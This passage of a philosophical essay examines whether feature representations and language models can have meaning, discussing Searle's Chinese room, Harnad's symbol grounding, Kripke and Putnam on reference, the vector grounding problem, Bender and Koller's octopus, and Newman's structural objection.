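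One objection is that APPLE is also a pattern, since the computer stores it as a string of bits. Chalmers replies that those bits always move together as a block, and that any other block would work equally well. In a distributed representation, each unit has its own effects. Suppose a network chooses what to eat by adding the numbers for sweetness and crispness. The apple scores 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, and the cricket ball scores 0. Swapping the two objects' names everywhere doesn't change the network's choices, but swapping their patterns while leaving the connections alone makes it choose the cricket ball.

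This comparison is not quite fair to symbols, because APPLE has links as well as a name. If someone gave all its links to CRICKET-BALL, the semantic network would also produce a false conclusion, that cricket balls have seeds. Chalmers thinks the most promising defence of symbolic programs is that tokens may get their content from how they interact. He accepts that this could be true, but thinks the patterns of interaction would then be better candidates for carrying meaning than the individual tokens.

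His weaker premise divides the ways of representing an apple like this:

| Representation | What the program works on | What stands for something | Does the weaker premise apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| node in a semantic network | APPLE | APPLE | yes |
| frame | values such as red and round | the same values, and the frame as a whole | yes, to the values |
| network with one unit per feature | the units | each unit, and the pattern as a whole | yes, to each unit |
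| distributed representation | units and connections | only patterns over many units | no |

Most feature structures don't escape the Chinese room argument. In a frame, the program works directly on the tokens *red* and *round*, which its designers intend to mean red and round. The frame for an apple is more complex than any of its values, but Chalmers says complex expressions get most of their meaning from their parts. If *red* has no meaning of its own, adding more features of the same kind won't help. A network whose units each stand for one property, like the ones for bleggs and rubes, has the same problem. The exception is a network whose individual units don't stand for anything by themselves. Law (1994) similarly concluded in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence* that the standard replies don't save traditional symbolic AI, but that systems resembling the brain's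 physical structure might still think.

Even a distributed representation may have no meaning. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how high-level semantics could come from low-level syntax, and adds that brains present the same mystery. Searle could also say that a man can compute the units of a distributed network by hand and see only numbers. Chalmers would expect that, since he never thought individual units meant anything. The dispute is then again about whether we can infer anything about the system from the man's ignorance.

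### Suggestive labels or every program?

The Chinese room resembles McDermott's renaming test, except that Searle took the English names away from whoever runs the program rather than from the programmer. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 3*, read the argument partly as a warning about such names. Their example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 whose vocabulary included "red", "block" and "pick up". It could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block, but it didn't have these concepts in any wider sense. They say that the later decline of symbolic AI supports Searle's feeling that its designers were missing something, but doesn't vindicate him.

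One commenter objected that Searle's argument applies to any AI a computer can run, and that symbolic AI failed for a different reason: writing down common knowledge by hand and reasoning with it became too complex. Armstrong answered that he had been looking for testable claims in the intuitions behind the argument, and that Searle was right to criticise misleading terms.

The commenter is right about what Searle meant. His first paper extends the argument to any Turing machine simulation of the mind, and in 1990 he explicitly applied it to neural networks. But the point about labels is easier to defend than the claim about every program. The renaming test leaves open whether the remaining structure has meaning, and Searle needed the third premise to rule that out.

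Armstrong and his co-authors also derive a prediction. If programs can't understand and understanding is hard to fake, a team that builds an AI from brain-like components should be more likely to succeed than one that programs an ordinary computer. Programs on ordinary chips now hold fluent conversations in Chinese. Either understanding is easier to fake than the prediction requires, or Searle was wrong about programs, and we can't tell which from the conversations alone.

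### Accepting or denying the third premise

Someone who accepts the third premise has to apply it to every program, including a complete simulation of a human brain. On that premise, adding features or connecting them better won't produce understanding if the machine only runs a program, so understanding must depend on something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives "brains cause minds" as Searle's other key claim. From this he inferred that a thinking machine would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric motor must produce at least as much power as a petrol engine to match it.

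He did not say exactly which powers these were. Churchland and Churchland remarked that the relevant powers can't include everything a brain can do, such as smell bad when it rots. They also described the engineer Carver Mead's artificial retina, a chip that responds to real light much as a cat's retina does, without any of the chemicals that neurons use. So anyone who accepts the premise still has to explain what brains have that a machine with the same organisation would lack.

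Someone who denies the premise has to accept that water pipes, or 10¹⁴ people with coloured tokens, could in principle understand Chinese. They also need to say which kinds of organisation are enough for understanding. McCarthy once wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that a theory with this result could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. A feature structure for apples is far more complex than a thermostat, but we can't work out where to draw the line from that alone.

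One of the three researchers who wrote the case study denies the premise differently, suggesting that people are purely syntactic beings too. On this view, human mental symbols correspond to real objects because evolution selected for people whose symbols corresponded to them. A thought about apples would then depend on both its place among other thoughts and the history that matched it to apples.

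## What connects features to the world?

Whether or not Searle's third premise is true, something has to connect a list of features to apples. The features can't do this alone, because inside a program "red" and "round" are symbols too. If APPLE has no meaning in the program until someone says what it stands for, neither does RED. A programmer could define RED as the colour of light with a wavelength of about 700 nanometres, but then COLOUR, LIGHT and WAVELENGTH would need definitions too.

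### Translation into Markerese

Fodor had proposed a kind of feature list himself long before he argued against prototypes. In 1963 he and the philosopher Jerrold Katz broke each sense of a word down into "semantic markers" such as (Human), (Male) and (Young), plus a remainder particular to that sense. They gave "bachelor" four senses: a man who has never married, a young knight who serves under another knight's banner, someone with a first degree, and a young male fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. The markers explain some of what speakers know. An "old bachelor" can't be the knight or the seal, because both of those senses include the marker (Young).

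The philosopher David Lewis objected in *General Semantics* (1970) that the markers are only the vocabulary of another language, which he called Markerese. Katz and Fodor's theory translates English into Markerese, but someone could know the translation of a sentence without knowing what would make the sentence true. For Lewis, "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", and a translation into Latin might serve as well. Here is a feature list for an apple, with its Latin translation:

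```
apple  =  fruit  +  red     +  round
malum  =  pomum  +  rubrum  +  rotundum
```

Someone who knows no Latin can't tell from the second line what a *malum* is, and a program can't tell from the first line what the markers refer to. Markers have an advantage over Latin because a theorist can design them to be unambiguous and easy to reason with, but this doesn't connect them to fruit.

Truth conditions don't supply the connection either. Lewis distinguished describing a language, as a system that pairs expressions with parts of the world, from explaining which facts about people make it the language they speak. Truth conditions are part of the description. A programmer can write down that RED is paired with the set of red things without changing anything in the program.

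### Horses and stripes

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds others, and never reaches anything but more characters. Someone learning Chinese as a second language might just manage it, in the way that people decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on a language they already know and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even with everything ever written in Chinese. A program that has only symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner. The symbol grounding problem is how its symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that depends on "the meanings in our heads".

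Harnad's solution starts from two human abilities. People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, and they can recognise a horse as a horse. To explain the first, he proposed *iconic representations*, which are analogue copies of the shapes that objects cast on the retina or another sense organ. On his account, people compare two horses by laying one icon over the other and registering how much they differ.

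The system cannot recognise a horse from icons alone, because there are too many of them and the icons of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. It also needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these from many icons and feedback about the right name.

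The name "horse" then connects to horses through this detector. If "stripes" has a detector too, the system can define a third word using symbols alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition "a horse with stripes" if they could already pick out horses and stripes. Harnad used the same definition to illustrate the Chinese dictionary, where it doesn't help because the learner can't yet pick out either.

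A list of features for an apple could work in the same way if enough of the features could be traced to detectors for colour, shape and taste. But Harnad didn't think detectors had meaning by themselves. He compared icons to the images in a camera, and called a set of names with detectors "an inert taxonomy" until the system can combine the names into statements. Joining the names with "&" won't always be enough, since a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

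### Cameras and arms

Some of Searle's critics had already suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see apples and arms to pick them. Searle called this the robot reply. He answered that it gives up the view he was attacking, because it admits that understanding takes causal connections with the world as well as a program. He then imagined the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. When an apple in front of the camera produces the character 红, he sees only the character.

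Harnad agreed that plugging a camera and motors into a finished symbol system is not enough. He thought people who proposed this badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the right objects, which he considered almost the whole problem of cognition. His own design has no separate level of symbols for the man to take over. How the system uses "horse" depends on its detectors as well as its rules, so to replace the whole system, the man would have to do the seeing himself.

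This defence works better for the sense organs than for what comes after them. A digital camera immediately turns light into numbers, which a neural network on an ordinary computer then multiplies and adds. The man could do this arithmetic by hand without ever seeing a horse. But his ignorance doesn't decide whether the robot's states are about apples, because the character 红 comes from an apple even if he doesn't know it.

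### Features that fit the wrong thing

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1970, that a name doesn't simply refer to whatever best fits the features people associate with it. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he had stolen the proof from a man named Schmidt. Kripke thought that when these people said "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", they would be saying something false about Gödel, not something true about Schmidt. The name would therefore refer to Gödel, who lacks the feature they associate with it, and not to Schmidt, who has it, so fitting the associated features is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

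Putnam made a similar argument about kinds of thing. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have listed the same features for "water", but the person on Earth would have been talking about H2O and the double about XYZ. Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He would have listed the same features for both, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he relied on other people who knew the difference.

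Not everyone shares these intuitions. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery and colleagues gave versions of the Gödel story to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. The New Jersey students gave Kripke's answer a little over half the time, and the Hong Kong students about a third of the time. The elm case seems safer, because if Putnam asked for an elm and got a beech, nobody would tell him he had received what he ordered.

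Kripke explained what a word refers to by the word's history, not by how well the speaker's beliefs match the object. Someone names a person or a kind of thing, and others pick up the name, intending to use it in the same way. The chain can continue through people who know very little, so a shopper who thinks that apples grow underground is still referring to apples, and is wrong about them. But the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a name's reference can change along the chain. "Madagascar" was a name for part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and used it for the island. Modern speakers inherited the name through that chain, but they use it to mean the island.

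### Too wrong about beavers

Even if false features don't prevent reference, Davidson thought no one could be wrong about everything. On his view, a belief gets its subject from its place among many other beliefs, and a great many of those have to be true. He asked whether ancient people who believed that the earth was flat had a belief about *this* earth, when they didn't think of it as a planet that goes round the sun.

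The white, 300-pound desert beavers that Yudkowsky credited to Davidson probably come from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who used a beaver example in a newspaper article about Davidson's ideas. In *Rorty on Davidson and Descartes* (2003), Brian Weatherson recommended the article but said its view had "lots of virtues, and the vice of being false".

Kripke's account and Davidson's give different answers when someone has the right history but the wrong beliefs. Suppose a girl learns the word "beaver" from an uncle who knows the animals well but jokingly tells her that they are white and live in deserts. On Kripke's account she has false beliefs about beavers, while on Davidson's she may have none about them at all. Most people would probably say that the uncle had misled her *about beavers*, which favours Kripke. If she had invented the desert animals herself and happened to call them "beavers",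 her beliefs would not be about beavers. Kripke can accept this too, because no chain would connect her to real beavers.

However, a chain may need a few true beliefs to start. A person who points at an apple on a branch and gives it a name could be naming the fruit, its peel, its colour or the whole tree. If they think of what they are naming as a kind of fruit, that rules out most other candidates. So reference may require some features of the right general sort, even if it doesn't require a long and accurate list.

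### An alarm in a greenhouse

A machine can also be connected to an object by responding to it. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to measure this connection in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. Within a given set of environments, a variable X inside a system is a symbol for a variable x in the world if knowing X allows one to predict x well.

Armstrong's clearest example is an alarm on the door of a greenhouse, which rings when the door opens and breaks a circuit. Suppose an intruder gets in on 50 nights out of 100. Anyone who has to guess about a particular night then has one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. The information they get from the alarm is this one bit minus the uncertainty that remains once they know whether it rang:

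I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

Here are invented numbers for three environments:

| Environment | Rings on nights with an intruder | Rings on nights without | Bits about intruders | Bits about the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all burglars use the door, no wind | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| some use a window, some wind | 40 | 10 | 0.28 | 1 |
| half use a window, strong wind | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the chance of an intruder is 80% if the alarm rings and 20% if it doesn't. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits. In the bottom row, the alarm is useless for detecting intruders but still tracks the door perfectly. Armstrong concluded that if the alarm's state means anything, it means something much closer to "the door has opened" than to "someone is inside".

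Other systems track intruders across more environments. A heat-sensitive camera also catches people who climb through the window, although a bear could set it off and a burglar could spray paint on the lens. A human guard is harder to fool. None of these systems is best everywhere, since a burglar disguised as a table might get past the guard but not the camera. Armstrong also argued that no system a computer could run would be right in every possible environment, so grounding is always a matter of degree.

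The account gives rich features a clear advantage. Armstrong describes a network that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, and there is no fact about which it stands for until the network has to deal with a white cat or a black dog. A machine that has sorted only red apples and green pears by color would have the same problem. If it also checked shape, smell and texture, it could still track apples when given a green apple or a pear painted red.

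But correlation doesn't explain what makes a false alarm false. An alarm that rang only on nights without an intruder would carry a full bit of information about intruders, and it would be wrong every night. And if the wind often opens the door, the alarm correlates better with "a person or the wind opened the door" than with "a person is inside". If the alarm stood for whatever it correlated with best, the wind could never cause a false alarm.

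The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same difficulty for minds. Dogs and blows to the head might both cause a certain mental state, but a theory should allow the state to mean dogs but not blows to the head. Armstrong can count errors only because he has already chosen what X is supposed to predict.

### What a state is for

When the wind sets off a burglar alarm, that is an error, however often it happens, because somebody installed the alarm to detect burglars. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this idea of function to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, mainly by predicting the next word or part of a word. These models calculate with vectors instead of named symbols, but a vector for "apple" that relates only to other vectors seems no better connected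 to the world than an entry in the Chinese dictionary.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "apple" to |
|---|---|
| referential | apples |
| sensorimotor | the system's images of apples and its movements for handling them |
| relational | other words, such as "fruit" and "crisp" |
| communicative | the way another speaker uses "apple" in a conversation |
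| epistemic | facts about apples in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. They apply this objection to Harnad's solution too, since linking the word "apple" to a stored image doesn't explain what makes it an image of an apple. But Harnad held that detectors have a causal connection with objects through a history of dealing with them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account also relies on causes and history.

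The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Similarly, some cells in the brain's visual areas have the function of detecting edges. If an optical illusion makes them fire when no edge is there, they misrepresent the scene, because they have failed to do what evolution selected them for.

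Language models meet the information condition indirectly, through text written by people who have seen and eaten apples. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how people know about enriched uranium. Most have never been near any, but their beliefs are still about uranium.

Showing that a model's states have the right function is harder, because success at predicting the next word depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore point to a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers. If a model sometimes says that apples grow on trees and sometimes that they grow underground, judges who care about accuracy prefer the first answer, and training makes such answers more likely. Internal states that carry correct information about apples help produce these answers, so training preserves them. Those states then have a function that concerns apples and not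 just words, and a false answer is an error even if it reads well. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a network predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before this stage of training, so it would be odd if such a minor stage determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's states don't have to be about anything for it to be impressive. Simple animals have states that are about things, while a complex system might not.

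It is also unclear what the judges select for. If they all shared a false belief about apples, training would reward it, so the states' function might be to match the judges' opinions rather than the facts. One could reply that the judges' opinions usually depend on the facts, at least for something as familiar as apples. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the right kind to look for, but says the vector grounding problem is still unsolved.

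An untrained model, whose settings are random, could in principle match a trained one exactly by chance. It would give the same answers about apples, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would not be about apples, or anything else, until it had some training of its own. If they are right, no set of features, however rich, could guarantee reference, because a model with the wrong history could have the same features.

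Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions down into simple actions for the robot to carry out. The model isn't trained on the robot's successes and failures, so on their account the robot adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. In a blog post on the published paper, they contrast SayCan with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and movements together. Training these systems can favour internal states because those states help the robot do things like pick up an apple.

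Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, likewise argue that an agent doesn't need a body if it can act in a consistent environment and learn from the results. They imagine an agent that sells software online and tracks which methods make money. Such an agent could find out for itself that a program doesn't run, but it would have to ask someone to find out that an apple was rotten.

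### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad replied to the first version of the paper, after skimming it, in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He says a word has *direct* grounding for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. Other words can have *indirect* grounding, through definitions and descriptions. Most words get their grounding indirectly, but they can't all do so. Here is a dictionary of four words:

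| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| apple | red fruit |
| red | like an apple |
| fruit | what comes from a tree |
| tree | what fruit comes from |

Someone who knows none of the words "apple", "red", "fruit" and "tree" can't learn them from definitions that lead only to one another. If they learn "apple" from actual apples, they can work out "red", but not "fruit" or "tree". If they also learn "tree" from actual trees, they can work out "fruit" too. Learning "red" and "fruit" directly would work equally well, so features don't have to come before objects. In a real dictionary, Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words learned directly would be enough to define all the rest.

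Harnad thinks a text-only model doesn't have even one such word, and that its sentences have meaning only for the people who read them. He doesn't think vectors make a difference, because computing with them is still manipulating symbols according to their shape. A robot might be different if it could recognise and handle enough things about as well as people can.

Blind people learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them. Harnad argues that this is not a counterexample, because they connect these descriptions to their own experience of other things. Similarly, someone who has never seen uranium has probably handled other metals. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model differs substantially from a human being because it depends completely on other people.

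The circularity of dictionary definitions shows that somebody must have dealt with the objects directly, but not that everyone who uses the words must have. The text a model learns from traces back to people who have picked and eaten apples, so if reference can pass from speaker to speaker, a model might be one more link in the chain. But the speakers in Kripke's and Putnam's examples could already connect many other words to objects directly, as Putnam could with "tree" even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

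Putnam himself rejected this extension to machines. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined a machine that could talk about apples but had no way of recognising one. The machine was causally connected to apples through the people who programmed it, but he thought this connection was too weak for its words to refer to them. If all apples disappeared, the machine would go on talking about them as before. This is less true of a language model that can search the web or learn from new text, since people would write about the disappearance, but the model's information would still come only from what they wrote.

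## Can relations among features fix what they mean?

Putnam's machine can't recognise an apple, but it links "apple" to many other words. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that such links make up most of a word's meaning. Critics use a short mathematical argument to reply that the same links could fit countless other subjects. Researchers have also begun to measure how much of a system's subject matter they can work out from its internal relations alone.

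### Postage stamps

According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from the inferences that lead to and from it and from its connections with other concepts. The word "and" is an easy case. Someone who hears "the apple is red and ripe" can infer that it is red and that it is ripe, and someone who knows both things can infer the whole sentence. A person who reasons this way knows what "and" means, even though the word doesn't stand for an object.

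Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, extend this view to postage stamps. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a link to the stamps themselves can't determine the concept. The concept depends instead on people paying for a stamp and attaching it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew straight away that they could buy stamps with a card.

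Another example, from the philosopher Ned Block, is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use it could say little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about force aren't meaningless.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Like colour, it is important for some concepts and not for others. On their view, whether a language model has the right roles is an empirical question about how its internal states relate to each other. They expect text to be good evidence about human thought because human thought produced it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity.

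Apples are a harder case than stamps. The word "water" has the same role on Earth and on Twin Earth but refers to different liquids, so many philosophers who accept conceptual roles add reference as a second ingredient of meaning. Roles also change easily. If every link in a role affects meaning, a child who learns that apples float no longer means quite the same thing by "apple", and no two people ever share a concept. Piantadosi and Hill describe such changes as enrichment, and point out that "water" already meant something before anyone knew about H2O. That is plausible, but the theory still needs a standard for when two roles are similar enough to count as the same concept.

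### Helen Keller at the pump

Rapaport calls his version of the theory syntactic semantics. He starts from the idea that syntax concerns relations among the members of one set, such as words, while semantics concerns relations between two sets, such as words and things. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, proposes to merge the two sets. People don't have apples in their heads, but they have internal representatives of apples, and these can sit in the same network as the words:

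```
NAME-OF(W1, C1)
LOOKS-LIKE(C1, V1)
TASTES-LIKE(C1, T1)
```

Here W1 is a mind's record of the word "apple", C1 is its concept of apples, and V1 and T1 are its records of how apples look and taste. The link from word to thing now has a counterpart inside the system, a link between two items there. Rapaport defines relations within a single system as syntactic, so a computer can handle this link.

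Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand, and Keller learned to copy the finger movements before she realised that they were names. She kept confusing "mug" with "water". In 1887 Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller suddenly understood that the movements named the cool liquid running over her hand. She later said that the key was learning that everything has a name. According to Rapaport, she understood this because she sorted what was already in her mind into words, objects and the naming relation between them.

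One objection is that Keller could feel the water, while the man in the Chinese room has only characters. Rapaport replies that touch also reaches the mind as a pattern of neurons firing, so a brain is as closed as a dictionary whose words lead only to other words. He argues that since "more symbols is all that a cognitive agent gets" and people still understand things, more symbols must be enough.

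Rapaport may be right that nobody can step outside their own mind and compare a thought with an apple, but it doesn't follow that a thought's relations to other thoughts fix what it is about. A photograph is of a particular person because light from their face helped to make it, and nobody has to compare the two for this to be true. Similarly, water caused Keller's sensation. A causal theorist can accept Rapaport's whole description of what is in Keller's mind and still say that its causes make it about water.

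Rapaport also holds that people understand one system in terms of another that they already understand. This chain has to stop somewhere, and he thinks it stops at a system that a person understands purely through its own internal relations. His theory therefore works only if relations are enough for understanding at that last step.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation

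M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A model that learns only by predicting text sees a great many examples of e and never an i, so they concluded that it can't learn which goes with which.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus notices that "coconut" appears in similar contexts to "mango", and "rope" to "nail". It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that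 answer worked before. Then a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has no idea what a stick is.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models now give sensible advice about bears and catapults. They were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, and many were also trained on images or people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text didn't matter and that other kinds of training data could help, so good answers from models trained on such data don't directly refute them.

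Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus story assumes, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. In their view, the octopus has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

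Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, side with the octopus's critics. They draw a diagram of how people and language models arrive at claims about the world. A person can consult and interpret texts, but a separate arrow representing experience also connects the person directly to the world. The model's route leads from a prompt through the trained network to a string of text, which a human reader then interprets. Since no arrow leads from the model to the world, they conclude that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using words that human authors have already connected to things. They accept that a model has systematic relations among its states, but deny that these relations give the states the meaning of human concepts, because human conceptual roles depend on the senses and on a practice of giving and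 asking for reasons.

The diagram sets out this view clearly but doesn't prove it, since Floridi and colleagues decided which arrows to draw. They also say that a model with a camera still has no access to the world, because it processes only digital images, which are further representations. Rapaport could say the same about signals from the retina. Floridi and colleagues explain the difference by appealing to people's rich experience, but a state might be about an apple even in a system that experiences nothing.

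### Any four objects will do

The mathematician Max Newman published the formal objection to relying on structure in 1928. Suppose a program contains four objects and one relation, all with random names:

```
G5(G1, G2)
G5(G2, G3)
G5(G3, G4)
```

The programmer had four pieces of fruit in mind, in order of size. Here is that reading next to another:

| | The programmer's reading | Another reading |
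|---|---|---|
| G1 | a cherry | a teapot |
| G2 | a plum | Napoleon |
| G3 | an apple | the Moon |
| G4 | a melon | a left shoe |
| G5 | is one size smaller than | holds for teapot and Napoleon, Napoleon and Moon, Moon and shoe |

The second reading makes all three lines true, absurd as it looks, because in logic a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Four objects give 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations on any four objects. Exactly 4! = 24 of these form a chain like the one in the program, one for each order of the objects. So for any four objects, some relation on them has the right structure.

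Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science can tell us about the structure of the physical world but not what its parts are like in themselves. Newman pointed out that if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing except how many things there are. Russell admitted he was right. The objection also applies to a network of features. If the features are about whatever stands in some relation with the right structure, then a thousand features could be about any thousand things.

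Putnam later made a related argument that starts from a complete set of true sentences and keeps them all true. Imagine a small world in which an apple hangs from a branch and a knife lies on a table. Now swap the apple with the knife and the branch with the table, and adjust the predicates to match:

| Expression | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| APPLE | the apple | the knife |
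| BRANCH | the branch | the table |
| KNIFE | the knife | the apple |
| TABLE | the table | the branch |
| FRUIT | true of the apple | true of the knife |
| HANGS-FROM | apple from branch | knife with table |
| LIES-ON | knife on table | apple with branch |

HANGS-FROM(APPLE, BRANCH) was true because the apple hangs from the branch. It is still true because the new relation holds between the knife and the table. Any other sentence built from these expressions, including ones with "not", "all" and "some", also keeps its truth value, and every valid inference remains valid. In Putnam's own example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees, but "A cat is on a mat" is true in the same circumstances as before.

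One could object that apples cause people to say "apple" and knives don't. Putnam answered that "cause" is just another word that someone could reinterpret. Lewis and others replied that causation itself connects the word to apples, whether or not anyone describes it. This seems right, but then relations among the words are not enough to fix what they mean.

Lewis also replied that some relations are more natural than others, because they reflect real similarities between things, and that a good interpretation should use natural relations wherever it can. This excludes the reading with the teapot and Napoleon, because its three pairs have nothing in common except being on the list. Giving some properties more weight to escape the ugly duckling theorem is the same kind of remedy.

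Yet the swapped reading of the apple and the knife is still possible. HANGS-FROM means "lies on", LIES-ON means "hangs from", and FRUIT could mean "is made of metal", all of which are natural. To rule this reading out, the network would need more facts, for instance that fruit grows and rots. A rival reading would then need natural relations that match those facts too, and these get harder to find with each addition. Rich features therefore help against Newman and Putnam, provided that some relations really are more natural than others, which is a fact about the world rather than the network.

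### One match out of 720

Newman's argument lets an interpreter make up the relation. Someone who already has another network, and knows what its links mean, has much less freedom. Suppose an English speaker has drawn links between things that people often mention together, and someone else has done the same in code:

```
English network        coded network
pip    - apple         G1 - G3
apple  - cherry        G1 - G4
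apple  - red           G1 - G6
cherry - red           G2 - G6
red    - fire          G3 - G4
fire   - smoke         G3 - G5
```

There are 6! = 720 ways to pair six codes with six words, but only one preserves every link. Pip and smoke each have a single link, and so do G2 and G5. Pip's neighbour, apple, has three links, as does G5's neighbour, G3, so G5 is pip and G3 is apple. Smoke's neighbour, fire, has two links, as does G2's neighbour, G6, so G2 is smoke and G6 is fire. Fire's other neighbour is red and G6's is G1, so G1 is red, which leaves G4 for cherry.

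This works because the English network has no symmetries, meaning that every way of shuffling its words changes some of the links. If smoke is removed from both networks, they can be matched in two ways. Pip is then linked to apple just as fire is linked to red, so swapping pip with fire and apple with red changes none of the links, and "apple" can't be told from "red". But Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that the share of graphs with any symmetry shrinks towards zero as the graphs grow. Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant *hamburger* or *chair* is therefore doubtful if the network is large and the reader has a similar one to compare it with.

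Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the test with the greenhouse alarm, gives another example of the value of a second system. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read. By itself, the encyclopaedia is almost useless. But one short text in both Linear A and English, though it contains very little information about the world, could let us read the whole work.

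Someone might also devise a key that turned a book of random characters into true English sentences, but that key would have to contain all the facts itself. A short key is enough for the real encyclopaedia because its writers connected their words to the same world that English speakers live in. On this account, the encyclopaedia has a kind of meaning that random characters lack, even while nobody can read it.

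Armstrong also describes how relations can provide evidence about meaning. Suppose we think that "gavagai" means either *rabbit* or *cooked meal*, and that "snark" means *fur*. If nearly every gavagai in the encyclopaedia has snark, "gavagai" probably means *rabbit*, and if almost none do, it probably means *cooked meal*. It becomes harder if "snark" could also mean *plate*:

| "gavagai" | "snark" | Chance that a gavagai comes with snark |
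|---|---|---|
| rabbit | fur | near 1 |
| rabbit | plate | near 0 |
| cooked meal | fur | near 0 |
| cooked meal | plate | near 1 |

A probability near 1 eliminates the two middle rows but can't decide between the others. Another word, perhaps one for *ears*, might decide between them if we had some idea what it meant. W. V. O. Quine, the philosopher who invented "gavagai", had in mind an alternative that is harder to rule out, *undetached rabbit part*. Such parts are present exactly when rabbits are, so simple probabilities of this kind can't separate the two meanings. Armstrong thinks this rarely matters to someone who only wants to use the word to make predictions.

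### Two minds with different dimensions

Distributed representations have positions in a space rather than named links that can be compared. Paul Churchland proposed a state-space semantics for them, in which a concept's content depends on its position in a space of neural activity. On this view, two people mean the same thing by "apple" if their concepts have similar positions.

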